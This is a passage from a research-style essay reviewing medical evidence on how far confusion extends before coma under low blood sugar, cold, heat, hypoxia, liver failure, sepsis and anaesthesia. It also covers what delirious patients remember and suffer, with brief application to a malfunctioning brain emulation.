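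The last part of the descent may be short. *Effects of Alda-1, an Aldehyde Dehydrogenase-2 Agonist, on Hypoglycemic Neuronal Death* reports an animal experiment in which large slow waves appeared in the EEG at an average blood glucose of 21 mg/dl, and the EEG went flat at an average of 18 mg/dl, about 23 minutes later. Individual animals varied by more than the difference between these averages.

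### Cold, heat and thin air

Doctors often measure consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). A score of 8 or below usually means coma. *An evaluation of the Swiss staging model for hypothermia using hospital cases* (Pasquier, Carron and colleagues, 2019) compared this scale with body temperature in 305 people with hypothermia. The temperature that best separated alert patients from those with impaired consciousness was 32.1 °C. The temperature that best separated impaired from unconscious patients was 27.5 °C, which is 4.6 °C lower.

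Confusion probably starts above 32.1 °C, because some of the patients' records used a simpler scale that counts a confused person who is awake as "alert". *A regional modification to the Revised Swiss System* (Gray, Pasquier and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which closer examination found that 12 of 45 alert patients were confused. Three of those 12 had a cardiac arrest, and none of the others did. The paper proposes making confusion a separate stage.

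People also differ greatly in how they respond to cold. About 90% of the patients with impaired consciousness had temperatures between 24.8 and 34.0 °C, a span twice as wide as the estimated range. At 30 °C, some patients were alert, some were impaired and some were unconscious. These differences make it hard to infer how wide the range is for any one person. Even if each patient were confused over a span of only 1 °C, the group would show confusion over a wide span if each patient's span fell at a different temperature.

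The effects of heat are even harder to divide into stages. Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Core body temperature responses during competitive sporting events*, collected measurements from 1,450 athletes, 172 of whom reached at least 40 °C. Only 41 of the 1,450 had any symptoms of heat illness. Eight of those 41 were cricketers who stayed below 40 °C, so at least 139 of the 172 had no symptoms. One marathon runner reached 41.9 °C without symptoms. In *Heatstroke*, a study of 873 patients in China, the median temperature was 40.8 °C and the median Glasgow Coma Scale score was 6. At the same temperature, one person can therefore finish a race while another is in a coma, depending on dehydration, age, how long the heat lasts and damage to other organs.

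For oxygen, the useful quantity is the pressure of oxygen in the air once it has been warmed and moistened in the airways. In millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), it is:

*inspired oxygen = 0.2095 × (air pressure − 47)*

The pressure of inspired oxygen is 149 mm Hg at sea level. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review, found mixed results at the lower altitudes that aircraft cabins simulate, but consistent impairments of memory and mental control from roughly 3,810 metres (12,500 feet), where the pressure is about 89 mm Hg. At 25,000 feet, where it is 49 mm Hg, people have 3 to 5 minutes of "useful consciousness", the time in which they can still do their job safely, according to *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*. They then become confused, and later unconscious. Some people would eventually pass out at lower altitudes too, which would make the range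 of confusion narrower than these figures imply.

### Liver failure

Doctors grade the effects of liver failure on the brain with the West Haven scale. *Hepatic Encephalopathy in the Hepato-Gastroenterology and Internal Medicine Department* describes its grades as follows.

| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No detectable change in personality or behaviour |
| 1 | Slight lack of awareness, euphoria or anxiety, short attention span, trouble with sums, altered sleep |
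| 2 | Lethargy or apathy, mild disorientation, subtle personality change, inappropriate behaviour, flapping tremor |
| 3 | Marked sleepiness or semi-stupor |
| 4 | Coma, with no response to speech or pain |

*Hepatic Encephalopathy* gives an adapted version that separates the grades more clearly. Patients in grade 1 are alert and attentive but have a physical sign such as slurred speech or tremor, or are obviously slower to think. In grade 2 they are awake but inattentive, and cannot do simple sums or remember a list of numbers. In this version, grades 2 and 3 are the confused range.

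Two of the four abnormal grades are therefore states of confusion. The grades are in order of severity, but nobody has shown that they are equally spaced, so confusion may not cover half of the range between normal function and coma. Blood ammonia cannot be used to measure the spacing, because it predicts the severity of an episode poorly.

### The thresholds side by side

| Disturbance | Normal | Thinking fails | Loss of consciousness | Share of normal value | Share of the way to coma | Sources |
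|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar (mg/dl) | 90 | 49, on cognitive tests | About 30, in emergencies | 21% | 32% | Mitrakou and colleagues; *Severe hypoglycemic coma with radiological evidence of hypoglycemic encephalopathy* |
| Cold (core temperature, °C) | 37 | 32.1, on the Glasgow Coma Scale | 27.5, on the same scale | 12% | 48% | Pasquier and colleagues |
| Heat (core temperature, °C) | 37 | No clear threshold | No clear threshold | – | – | Singh and colleagues; *Heatstroke* |
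| Thin air (inspired oxygen, mm Hg) | 149 | 89, on cognitive tests | 49, after some minutes | 27% | 40% | *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*; *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* |
| Liver failure (West Haven grade) | 0 | 2, at the bedside | 4, at the bedside | – | – | *Hepatic Encephalopathy*; *Hepatic Encephalopathy in the Hepato-Gastroenterology and Internal Medicine Department* |

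In the three cases with usable numbers, the range of confusion covers roughly a third to a half of the distance from normal function to coma. This is probably too high for blood sugar and oxygen, because someone who does slightly worse on a memory test is not delirious. The 17 people in Osorio and colleagues' experiment were well below the level at which tests first detect a problem, and nobody would have diagnosed delirium in them. Even so, the range is unlikely to be negligible, since doctors regularly see people confused by each of these causes.

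### EEG grades in sepsis

In sepsis, doctors can't measure the disturbance with a single quantity like blood sugar, but the EEG gives a rough scale. In 1992, Young and colleagues studied 69 patients with sepsis, 49 of whom had some degree of encephalopathy, and sorted their EEGs into five classes. *A summary of the current diagnostic methods* gives the mortality in each class.

| Class | EEG | Mortality |
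|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0% |
| 2 | Too much theta activity (4 to 8 cycles a second) | 19% |
| 3 | More delta activity (below 4 cycles a second) | 36% |
| 4 | Three-phase waves | 50% |
| 5 | Nearly flat, or bursts of activity between flat stretches | 67% |

Only class 5 closely resembles a clean failure, and even in that class a third of the patients survived. Classes 2 to 4 all have slow but organised activity. Some patients in these three classes would have been confused and others already comatose, so the classes do not mark where confusion begins or ends.

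A patient can also have an abnormal EEG without seeming confused. *Clinical neurophysiological assessment of sepsis-associated brain dysfunction* reports that 87% of 62 patients with sepsis had an abnormal EEG, including half of those with no sign of encephalopathy. Sedatives make the EEG harder to interpret. In *Early Standard Electroencephalogram Abnormalities Predict Mortality in Septic Intensive Care Unit Patients*, 42% of the 110 patients were sedated during the recording. After adjustment for other factors, patients whose recordings were dominated by delta activity had about three times the odds of dying in intensive care, though the estimate was very uncertain (1.08 to 10.4 times).

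### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the most controlled case, because an anaesthetist takes the same person from waking to unconsciousness and back with a known dose of a drug. Ether worked slowly enough for doctors to see the stages in between. In the classic scheme of the American anaesthetist Arthur Guedel, patients first felt less pain, then entered a stage of excitement in which they might shout, struggle, hold their breath or vomit. They became still enough for surgery only after this stage.

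Guedel's excitement stage begins when the patient loses consciousness, so it may not be confusion in the ordinary sense. An observer cannot easily tell whether a struggling patient is terrified or experiencing nothing. Still, the stage shows that a brain on its way to deep anaesthesia can produce vigorous, disordered behaviour before it becomes quiet.

Modern drugs make this stage easy to miss. An injection of propofol usually takes an adult through it in under a minute, often with no visible excitement. But at low doses, some people become restless and talkative instead of sleepy, and their EEG shows stronger fast rhythms, at about 13 to 25 cycles a second.

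This is odd, because propofol strengthens inhibition. McCarthy, Brown and Kopell proposed an explanation in 2008, based on simulated networks of neurons. In their simulations, the drug made inhibitory signals stronger and longer. The inhibitory neurons also had a slow potassium current that normally restrains their firing. When inhibition increased moderately, it interacted with this current and caused neurons that had been firing together to split into groups that fired in turn. The groups' combined rhythm was faster than the original one.

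In Brunel's network, which has no such current, stronger inhibition lowered the firing rate. McCarthy, Brown and Kopell's model suggests that in more realistic neurons, a uniform increase in inhibition can first make a network more active in some respects. The model explains a change in the EEG better than it explains restlessness or talkativeness, since a network of this kind doesn't produce behaviour.

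Patients can also become confused and agitated as they wake from an anaesthetic. This is called emergence delirium, and it is especially common in young children given the gas sevoflurane. It usually passes within about half an hour. Delirium that begins in the days after an operation is a different problem, and lighter sedation may not prevent it. Vlisides and Avidan describe a trial in which 200 people had surgery for a broken hip under spinal anaesthesia. Delirium followed in 34% of those lightly sedated and 39% of those heavily sedated, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

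### Fast and slow onset

As a disturbance worsens, the time a person spends confused is the width of the range divided by the speed of the change. People usually lose consciousness within 10 to 20 seconds of their heart stopping, which leaves at most a few seconds for confusion. High gravitational forces can act almost as quickly by draining blood from the head. *Factors Maintaining Cerebral Circulation* gives pressures of about 30 to 40 mm Hg for the first visual symptoms and about 20 mm Hg for fainting, a gap that a pilot in a hard turn could cross in seconds. Lack of oxygen can act quickly or slowly, with useful consciousness lasting less than 15 seconds at 50,000 feet and 3 to 5 minutes at 25,000 feet.

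Blood sugar generally changes more slowly. Mitrakou, Mokan and colleagues (1993), in *Influence of plasma glucose rate of decrease on hierarchy of responses*, lowered it to 66 mg/dl over 30 minutes in ten volunteers. From a starting level of about 90 mg/dl, that is a fall of 0.8 mg/dl a minute. At that rate, it would take about 24 minutes to cross a 19 mg/dl range of confusion. The volunteers responded the same way when their blood sugar fell to 66 mg/dl in slow steps, but this does not show whether speed affects confusion, because 66 mg/dl is well above the level at which thinking fails.

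If a disturbance stops getting worse partway, a person can stay in the range of confusion for much longer. A patient with liver failure may stay in grade 2 or 3 for days. The soldiers who took BZ at Edgewood were delirious for several days because the drug left their bodies slowly. In such cases the time spent confused depends on how long the cause lasts, and the speed of onset hardly matters.

Slow changes also give the brain time to adapt. After acclimatising for weeks, climbers have reached the summit of Everest, at over 29,000 feet, without bottled oxygen, while someone taken there suddenly from sea level would soon pass out. Verhulst and colleagues found that people with type 1 diabetes, who often have low blood sugar, first noticed symptoms at about 54 mg/dl instead of 61. This adaptation may be less helpful, since some of them may only have become worse at noticing that something was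 wrong.

### How often a global disturbance ends in confusion

In the hypothermia data, the share of non-alert patients who were impaired but conscious depends greatly on which patients researchers count. Of the 122 patients from two Swiss hospitals, 43 were not alert, and 23 of those (53%) were impaired but conscious. Pasquier and colleagues' other 183 cases came from published reports. Of the 173 who were not alert, only 24 (14%) were impaired but conscious. Doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case, such as a patient who survived with no heartbeat, than a case of brief confusion.

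At a New York hospital's emergency department, 125 visits in one year were for symptoms of low blood sugar. In 65 of them, just over half, the patient was in a coma or had a severely reduced level of consciousness, while 38 involved confusion or bizarre behaviour.

Hospital figures for delirium probably overstate how often a disturbance of the whole brain ends in confusion. Someone whose heart stops at home may die before anyone assesses them for delirium. Intensive care also gives people more time to be confused, by keeping them alive in states that would otherwise soon have killed them. The body's own defences help to keep most disturbances moderate. When blood sugar falls, for example, adrenaline starts to rise well before thinking fails. No such defences limit the effects of a wrong number in software.

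Errors also occur in the other direction. Vlisides and Avidan report that common bedside tests detect only about 30% of the delirium that specialists find. The choice of definition can change the count even more. *Sepsis-associated encephalopathy*, a 2025 review, cites a study of children with sepsis in which strict EEG criteria identified encephalopathy in 26.9% and lenient criteria in 96.2%. Because doctors identify coma by a lack of response, some patients they classify as comatose may still have experiences.

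The size of the disturbance probably matters more than any of these biases. Suppose, as an illustration, that blood sugar is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 90 mg/dl, and that confusion begins below 49 and coma below 30. Then 46% of cases would be normal, 21% confused and 33% comatose. Now suppose instead that the level is 90 mg/dl divided by a factor between 1 and 1,000, with factors of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 equally likely. Only 9% of cases would then be normal and 7% confused, while 84% would be comatose. Confusion is a likely result of moderate errors, but if most errors are enormous, most will cause coma instead.

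## What delirious patients experience and remember

Most people who remember being delirious say that it distressed them, and fear is the emotion they mention most often. But many patients remember nothing, and some may remember things they did not experience at the time, so it is hard to estimate how many delirious people suffer. In one study of 203 patients, the share who suffered could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on what one assumes about those who do not remember the episode.

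### What patients describe

Most of the evidence about what delirium is like comes from interviews with people who have recovered. Best, Kuzmik and colleagues (2026), in *Delirium‐Related Distress of Hospitalised Older Adults*, found only 14 qualitative studies of older patients, their relatives and their nurses. One included interviews with 50 patients, but another with only five.

Those five patients, aged 68 to 90, all perceived everything going on around them and could not concentrate on any one thing. The researchers called this "wide open senses". Patients can also remember their attention failing. *Delirium-related distress in hospital* (Campbell, DiGiacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 30 people who had delirium on top of dementia. Among those who remembered the delirium, the most common memories were of trouble holding or shifting their attention, disorientation, apathy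 and restlessness.

Patients often misread their surroundings. Darbyshire, Greig and colleagues (2016), in *I Can Remember Sort of Vivid People…but to Me They Were Plasticine*, reanalysed interviews with 40 former patients of British intensive care units. Many had not realised that they were ill or in hospital, and some thought they were on a ship, a train or a spaceship. One woman, who could feel a pipe in her throat and see wires on her arms and legs, concluded that kidnappers were holding her in a clinic somewhere like Dubai. A man felt that he was something like a washing machine built into a shop, and that people came by now and then to adjust him, possibly because staff were changing the settings on his ventilator.

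These patients were still trying to explain what they perceived, and the kidnapping theory made some sense given the evidence. The same woman dreamt that a gang had cut off her little finger. When she woke, she counted her fingers repeatedly, got four every time, and was convinced that it had happened. But Darbyshire and colleagues warn that the details of patients' dreams and hallucinations rarely matched real events directly, so experiences with a clear explanation, like the ventilator, may be exceptions.

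Hallucinations are common but not universal. Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026), in *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, interviewed 77 patients in northern Germany with an average age of 82. Forty-six reported visual hallucinations and 17 reported auditory ones. Patients described shadows behind them, building blocks flying towards them, a tall doctor who dissolved into a ghost, and a room full of sums that kept one patient busy.

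Some experiences of delirium are pleasant. For *Experiences of undergoing cardiac surgery among older people diagnosed with postoperative delirium*, Lingehall and colleagues interviewed older people a year after heart surgery (47, according to Campbell and colleagues). Some found it consoling to meet gnomes or dead relatives, while others described a nightmare in which ordinary things looked dangerous and the staff turned into silhouettes. About a third of Tietgen and colleagues' patients remembered some moments as bizarre or even funny.

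Persecutory beliefs often involve the staff. One woman interviewed by Darbyshire and colleagues was terrified of a doctor who she thought was trying to switch off her tubes, although she doubts that he ever treated her. A German patient believed that the hospital was a fake and the staff were murderers. One of the eight patients interviewed in Poland for *Patients’ and Relatives’ Experiences of Delirium in the Intensive Care Unit* thought that someone was poisoning them. *Patient Interviews Provide ICU Delirium Insight* (2015), a press release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes interviews with ten patients in Canada, some of whom had believed that their families were also in danger.

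Many patients tried to tell someone what was happening and failed. *Patient recall of intensive care delirium* (la Cour et al., 2024) drew on interviews with 30 survivors of intensive care. Poor short-term memory made it harder for them to communicate, which left them feeling more isolated, neglected and out of control. Treatment causes part of the problem, since a breathing tube also stops clear-headed patients from talking.

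Knowing that something is wrong does not necessarily help delirious patients. Several of Darbyshire and colleagues' interviewees knew they were mixing up reality with things they heard from visitors or the television, but still could not tell which was which.

These accounts are vivid, but Darbyshire and colleagues did not know which of their 40 interviewees had been diagnosed with delirium. The interviews took place in 2005 and 2006, but some of the hospital stays dated back as far as 1994. The original researchers recruited some participants through charities and support groups, which may attract people with more distressing memories.

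Family carers' accounts provide a little corroboration of what patients remember. Cohen and colleagues interviewed 34 patients with advanced cancer and 37 family carers for *Delirium in advanced cancer leading to distress in patients* (2009). Most of the patients and all of the carers had vivid memories of the delirium, and their descriptions were consistent. Families had presumably talked about it before the interviews, but the agreement is some evidence that patients do not simply make these stories up later.

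### Measuring recall and distress

Several studies have used the Delirium Experience Questionnaire, which the psychiatrist William Breitbart and colleagues designed. After the patient recovers, an interviewer asks, "Do you remember being confused?" Patients who say yes are asked whether the experience was distressing, rate the distress from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and describe what happened. The interviewer asks those who say no whether it is distressing not to remember.

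The second rating therefore measures distress about a gap in memory and cannot show whether the patient was distressed during the delirium. The opening question is also flawed, because someone who still believes that kidnappers held her in Dubai could honestly say she does not remember being confused. Campbell and colleagues note that researchers have reported only face and content validity for the questionnaire, meaning roughly that its questions look sensible and cover the subject. Nobody seems to have checked the answers against patients' distress at the time.

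*The delirium experience* (Breitbart et al., 2002) studied 154 cancer patients who became delirious in hospital. Of these, 101 recovered completely and answered a questionnaire, and 54 of them (53.5%) remembered the episode. Their average distress was 3.2 out of 4. Delusions were the best predictor of distress, and the odds of distress were about eight times as high in patients who had them (odds ratio 7.9). Patients with hypoactive delirium were just as distressed as those with the hyperactive form. This result covers only patients who remembered the episode, but it is a good reason not to assume that a quiet patient is calm.

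Bruera and colleagues interviewed 99 patients with advanced cancer in 2009, each with a family carer. Of these patients, 73 remembered being delirious, and 59 of the 73 said it had been distressing.

A later study followed 322 hospital patients whom other doctors had referred to psychiatrists. Researchers interviewed 203 of them after they recovered. Only 71 remembered being confused, but 61 of them had found it distressing. About half reported moderate distress and a fifth severe or very severe distress. When the 61 described the experience in their own words, 49% mentioned fear and 15% anxiety. Insomnia was the most common source of distress, but the distress it caused was usually mild. Visual hallucinations were the second most common source and tended to cause moderate to severe distress.

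| Study | Patients interviewed | Remembered the delirium | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breitbart and colleagues | 101 | 53.5% | Average of 3.2 out of 4 among those who remembered |
| Bruera and colleagues | 99 | 74% | 81% of those who remembered |
| Hospital patients referred to psychiatrists | 203 | 35% | 86% of those who remembered |
| *Measuring the distress related to delirium in older surgical patients* (2019) | 102 | – | Median of 8 out of 10 among those who remembered |
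| Tietgen and colleagues | 77 | 86% | 67.5% of all patients reported fear or anxiety |

In earlier studies, between 28% and 94% of patients remembered their delirium. Fuller's *Delirium recall*, a review of 12 studies, concluded that most participants remembered their episodes. Some of the variation comes from who takes part. Tietgen and colleagues, for example, excluded people with severe dementia, who would probably have remembered less. Results also depend on what patients are asked. In the same study, 66 patients said they remembered feeling confused, but only 49 could describe the experience in any detail.

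The studies also conflict on whether people remember severe delirium better than mild delirium. In Breitbart and colleagues' study, all patients with mild delirium remembered it, compared with 55% of those with moderate delirium and 16% of those with severe delirium. These figures should be treated with some caution because they come from Campbell and colleagues' review, which mistakenly gives the number of patients as 10. Among the 203 hospital patients, by contrast, those who remembered had been more severely delirious. About a third of that group had symptoms so mild that they may not have met the full criteria for delirium. Possibly, though nobody has tested this directly, recall is highest at intermediate severity, because very mild confusion leaves little to remember and very severe confusion prevents memories from forming.

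Patients with purely hypoactive (quiet) delirium are badly under-represented in the two studies that report the form of delirium in most detail. They make up only 13 of the 203 hospital patients and 6 of Tietgen and colleagues' 77, even though this form is the most common in intensive care. Doctors are more likely to call a psychiatrist about a shouting patient than a quiet one.

### How many patients suffer

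The answers of those who remember put limits on the total. Let *r* be the share of patients who remember the delirium, *d* the share of those patients who found it distressing, and *q* the unknown share of the other patients who were distressed at the time. The share of all patients who suffered is:

*r × d + (1 − r) × q*

For the 203 hospital patients, *r* is 35% and *d* is 86%, so the first term is 30%. The second term depends entirely on *q*.

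| Assumed distress among patients who remember nothing | Share of all 203 patients who suffered |
|---|---|
| None of them | 30% |
| A quarter | 46% |
| Half | 63% |
| The same as among those who remember (86%) | 86% |
| All of them | 95% |

The lowest and highest totals are 65 percentage points apart, which is the share of patients who remember nothing of their delirium. The range is narrower in Bruera and colleagues' figures, from 60% to 86%, because more of their patients remembered.

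Even these limits leave out patients who never answered the questions. Of the original 322 patients, 40 died and 75 left hospital while still delirious, and the researchers could not trace another four. If all 322 are counted, the known sufferers make up only 19%, and the upper limit is 97%.

The lower limit also depends on people remembering their distress accurately. If a quarter of the 61 patients who reported distress had not felt it at the time, the figure for the 203 would fall from 30% to about 23%. And "suffered" covers everything from mild unease to terror. Only about 6 or 7% of the 203 reported severe or very severe distress, so there is much better evidence that delirium is often distressing than that it is often unbearable.

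### Patients who remember nothing

One way to estimate *q* is to assess patients while they are delirious. McCartney, Noble and colleagues did this with 120 patients in Edinburgh, whose median age was 86, in *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium* (2025). Researchers looked for signs of distress such as frowning, asked "How are you feeling?" and "Is anything bothering you?", and scored distress from 0 to 3. At the first assessment, 64% of patients showed some distress and 25% moderate to severe distress.

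Delirium may not have caused all of this distress, since old and ill people in hospital have other reasons to be upset. Over the whole study, researchers found distress in 63% of assessments of delirious patients and 25% of assessments of those who had recovered. They made only 28 assessments of recovered patients, but found no moderate or severe distress in any of them.

If 64% of the hospital patients with no memory of their delirium had also been distressed, 72% of the 203 would have been distressed overall. This is a rough guess, because those patients were much younger (47 on average), and McCartney and colleagues used a new scoring method and did not check which of their patients later remembered anything. They also excluded patients who were highly distressed or had highly distressed families, so their figures may be too low.

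A delirious patient who looks terrified, tries to get away and says that someone wants to kill them gives the same evidence of fear as anyone else would. If they have forgotten the episode a week later, that is only weak evidence that they felt nothing. Breitbart and colleagues found that impaired short-term memory was the strongest predictor of whether patients could recall the episode. We would expect this if the patients who recall nothing had experiences but did not store them.

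But some of these patients may really have felt less. The most severely delirious may be less aware as well as less able to form memories, and either could explain a low recall rate among them. Fear may also need some continuity, since someone who loses track of the last few seconds might be unable to dread anything for long. However, they might also keep discovering the same threat as if for the first time.

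Patients can also be distressed without showing it, as the case of the almost unresponsive doctor with COVID-19 shows. Observers who looked only for frowning or struggling would probably miss some of this distress. McCartney and colleagues' two questions help, but only with patients who can answer them.

Researchers must wait for patients to recover before interviewing them, which excludes many patients. In the Edinburgh study, only 18 of 120 patients recovered fully during follow-up of up to nine days, and almost a quarter of the 120 had died within 12 weeks. Interview studies therefore describe only what people who recovered and could talk about their delirium remember. Patients who died delirious may have had a different experience.

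### False and missing memories

The best evidence against trusting patients' memories comes from a trial of two ways of managing sedation. Burry and colleagues followed 297 people who had survived intensive care on a ventilator, and interviewed 289 of them at least once. *Recall of ICU Stay in Patients Managed With a Sedation Protocol* (2015) reports that 70% had delusional memories 28 days after leaving intensive care. Patients diagnosed with delirium were no more likely to have such memories than the others.

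If people without delirium have the same strange memories, those memories may not be evidence about delirium. They could come from ordinary nightmares, from sedation, or from the period of waking up, when a person tries to turn a few fragments of sound and pain into a story. In that last case, the person might remember days of imprisonment that took a few minutes to imagine. The fear would still be real, but it would have lasted only those few minutes.

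Missed diagnoses could also hide a connection between delirium and delusional memories. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all patients were delirious and 80% of them had delusional memories, compared with 60% of the others. If bedside tests detected only 30% of the delirious patients, roughly the rate Vlisides and Avidan report, researchers would count the remaining 70% as not delirious. The measured difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 12, which a study of 289 people could easily fail to detect.

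However, *Wanting to Forget*, a case report on a former intensive care patient, cites evidence that people who were delirious have fewer factual memories and more intrusive delusional ones. It reports that 25 to 73% of patients have delusional or hallucinatory memories after critical illness, so Burry and colleagues' figure is near the top of the range. Delirium and delusional memories are probably connected, but a delusional memory alone is not good evidence that someone was delirious.

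The effects of sedation are also unclear. *Patients' memories from intensive care unit* cites an earlier review suggesting that deep sedation and steroids contribute to delusional memories. In Burry and colleagues' trial, however, such memories were unrelated to the total dose of benzodiazepines or opioids. Patients who remembered nothing of intensive care had received lower daily doses than those who remembered something. This is surprising, since benzodiazepines are known to impair memory, and it suggests that the illness itself accounts for much of the amnesia.

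Burry and colleagues' results also show that patients who say they remember nothing of intensive care often remember something. On the third day after intensive care, 28% of patients said they did not remember being there, yet 90% reported at least one emotional memory when interviewers asked about specific kinds of memory. At least 18% of patients must therefore have done both, which is most of those who said they remembered nothing. A single yes-or-no question about recall, like the one that opens the Delirium Experience Questionnaire, could miss such patients.

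In *Intrusive memories of hallucinations and delusions after intensive care*, Wade, Brewin and Weinman found something similar in 157 patients. While still in hospital, 47% had intrusive memories, which came back unbidden, and more than half of these memories included hallucinations. The 45% of patients who remembered little of their stay were more likely to have intrusive memories. *Cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder following critical illness* offers an explanation. Strong drugs, broken sleep and varying levels of consciousness may leave disorganised memories that consist mostly of sensations. Patients cannot easily connect these with the rest of their lives, but a sound or smell can bring them back.

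Other distortions make delirium seem milder or shorter in retrospect. In Burry and colleagues' study, memories of panic and confusion faded over time, so late interviews may understate both. Tietgen and colleagues compared patients' estimates of how long they had been delirious with hospital records. Of the 77 patients, 34 remembered the delirium as shorter than it was, and only three as longer. Memory can exaggerate distress in some patients and hide it in others, and the evidence doesn't show which error is larger.

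### Post-traumatic stress afterwards

For some people the distress continues well after the delirium ends. In the surgical study with a median distress score of 8 out of 10, Partridge and colleagues found that the distress persisted a year later. Tietgen and colleagues spoke to 29 of their patients again after three months, and ten were still distressed by the delirium or afraid it would return. One had been physically restrained and called it "the worst thing that ever happened to me". Campbell and colleagues describe patients who avoided their doctor in case they were sent back to hospital, or were afraid to fall asleep.

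A few patients still believe their delusions after the delirium ends. *Case Report: Persistent delusional memories after postoperative delirium* (2026) describes a woman who developed delirium after heart surgery. For almost a year she was convinced that her memories of persecution on the ward were true, although her thinking was otherwise intact and she was having psychotherapy.

It is less clear how much delirium raises the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Association of delirium with post-traumatic stress disorder* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies with 2,533 participants. Eight could be combined in the main analysis, which gave an odds ratio of 1.69. Removing one study as an outlier raised the odds ratio to 3.31, the figure given in the abstract.

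If 10% of patients without delirium developed PTSD, an odds ratio of 1.69 would mean that about 16% of those with delirium did, while 3.31 would mean about 27%. The study that Yang and colleagues removed was the largest of the 11, with 567 patients. Its result may have differed because it used another questionnaire, and four studies that shared a questionnaire gave fairly consistent results, with an odds ratio of 2.80. Still, removing the largest study because it disagrees with the others is risky, and the lower figure should have been more prominent.

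Patients who become delirious also tend to be sicker, and severe illness is frightening in itself. Four studies that adjusted for other differences between patients gave a combined odds ratio of 3.96, with a wide margin of error (1.85 to 8.50). Most of the 11 studies did not make clear whether they had excluded people who already had PTSD. One of them, a Danish study of 299 intensive care patients, found no association between delirium and PTSD, anxiety or depression. But according to Campbell and colleagues, memories of delusions were associated with anxiety two months later, so patients' memories may matter more than the diagnosis.

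### Whether forgotten distress matters

The argument for counting forgotten distress is that terror is bad because of how it feels at the time, and losing the memory later does not change how it felt. So if patients who remember nothing were terrified, their terror was as bad at the time as anyone else's.

Most people seem to accept this when they are choosing in advance. Two operations might have the same medical result, but in one the patient is awake and in agony and then receives a drug that erases the memory, while in the other the patient is unconscious. Almost everyone would pay something to have the second, and it would be strange to call them irrational.

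In the early twentieth century, doctors gave many women in labour "twilight sleep", a mixture of morphine and scopolamine, one of the drugs that later made soldiers delirious at Edgewood. Many of the women screamed and thrashed, and staff sometimes strapped them to their beds, but they remembered little of it afterwards. The amnesia explains why patients were satisfied with the treatment even though they may have suffered during it.

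The main reply is that distress matters mostly because of its place in a person's life. A trauma has to be remembered to spoil someone's sleep, change their plans or make them afraid of hospitals. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to support this reply. A patient wakes up in hospital and cannot remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour later today. He hopes it was the ten hours, so he hardly seems to mind pain that is over and forgotten.

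But the patient's preference probably has more to do with time than with memory. People are also relieved when pain they remember clearly is over, and nobody concludes that the pain was harmless. If asked a week earlier, he would surely have chosen the single hour, even knowing that he would forget either operation.

A more radical version of the reply is that memory is part of what makes someone the same person over time. A delirious patient who leaves no memories would then be only loosely connected to the one who recovers, and the distress would not harm the recovered patient. Even so, somebody was still distressed. Another problem for the view is that 40 of the hospital patients died while delirious. None of them lived to remember anything, but it is hard to believe that it therefore made no difference whether their last days were peaceful or terrifying.

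Lasting memories of delirium do further harm, so an episode that someone remembers is usually worse overall than one they forget. Forgotten distress therefore deserves less weight than remembered distress, but it still deserves some. The same would apply to an emulation. Its operators could erase a delirious episode by restoring a copy saved beforehand, which would prevent lasting trauma but would not undo whatever the emulation had already felt.

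## Where the fear in delirium comes from

Delirium has no single typical mood. People in alcohol withdrawal are often terrified, people short of oxygen are sometimes cheerful, and people with liver failure or a vitamin deficiency can seem indifferent. The disturbance in the brain probably causes much of the fear that patients describe, but so do pain, restraint and strangers with needles, which an emulation might never encounter. Nobody seems to have cleanly separated these causes, so any estimate of how frightened a faulty emulation would be is rough.

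### Mood in different kinds of delirium

Delirium tremens is the form of delirium best known for terror. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, describes its hallucinations as often visual and often frightening, but gives no count of patients. Much of the fear may come from alcohol withdrawal itself rather than the confusion. According to *Complications of Alcohol Withdrawal*, marked signs of anxiety commonly appear 12 to 48 hours after the last drink. Most people in withdrawal never become delirious, so many of those who are anxious are clear-headed.

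Evidence that oxygen lack causes euphoria comes more from anecdotes than from measurements. In 1875 the French balloonist Gaston Tissandier rose to about 8,000 metres with two companions, both of whom died. Tissandier later wrote that he had felt an inner joy and no sense of danger.

Low oxygen appears less pleasant in experiments. Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, had 23 people breathe air with 9% oxygen for 15 minutes, equivalent to an altitude of 6,200 metres. Four reported euphoria, compared with two when breathing ordinary air through the same device. Four reported anxiety with low oxygen, and four with ordinary air. Participants typically rated how they felt overall about one point out of ten lower with low oxygen, and their breathing became steadily less comfortable. Ten of the 23 never noticed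 that they were short of oxygen.

These volunteers were hardly delirious, since they did no worse on two mental tests. The symptom questionnaire was also not very specific, because 17 of them reported some confusion while breathing ordinary air.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2020) questioned 341 military aircrew in Taiwan after a training session at a simulated 25,000 feet (*Comparison of hypobaric hypoxia symptoms*). Of these, 44% reported poor concentration and 16% reported anxiety, but the questionnaire did not include euphoria. When the same people recalled their previous session, about four years earlier, only 8% reported anxiety. The earlier session may have been calmer, but people may also forget how anxious they were, which would help to explain why lack of oxygen has a reputation for making people cheerful.

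Longer exposure seems mostly unpleasant. In *Effects of fermentable fiber and polyphenol supplementation on mood and cognition*, 13 people who spent about a day and a half at a simulated 4,300 metres had more tension, fatigue and depression than at 500 metres. *The Possible Importance of Glutamine Supplementation to Mood and Cognition in Hypoxia* describes a similar trend in 18 men at simulated altitudes of up to 4,400 metres. Euphoria does occur, but *Early adaptation to high‐altitude* lists it alongside irritability and hostility.

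Carbon dioxide may explain why thin air is less frightening than suffocation. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which people at altitude continue to breathe out. A patient whose lungs are failing may retain it and feel starved of air. Two people equally short of oxygen can therefore feel very differently about it if only one of them is retaining carbon dioxide.

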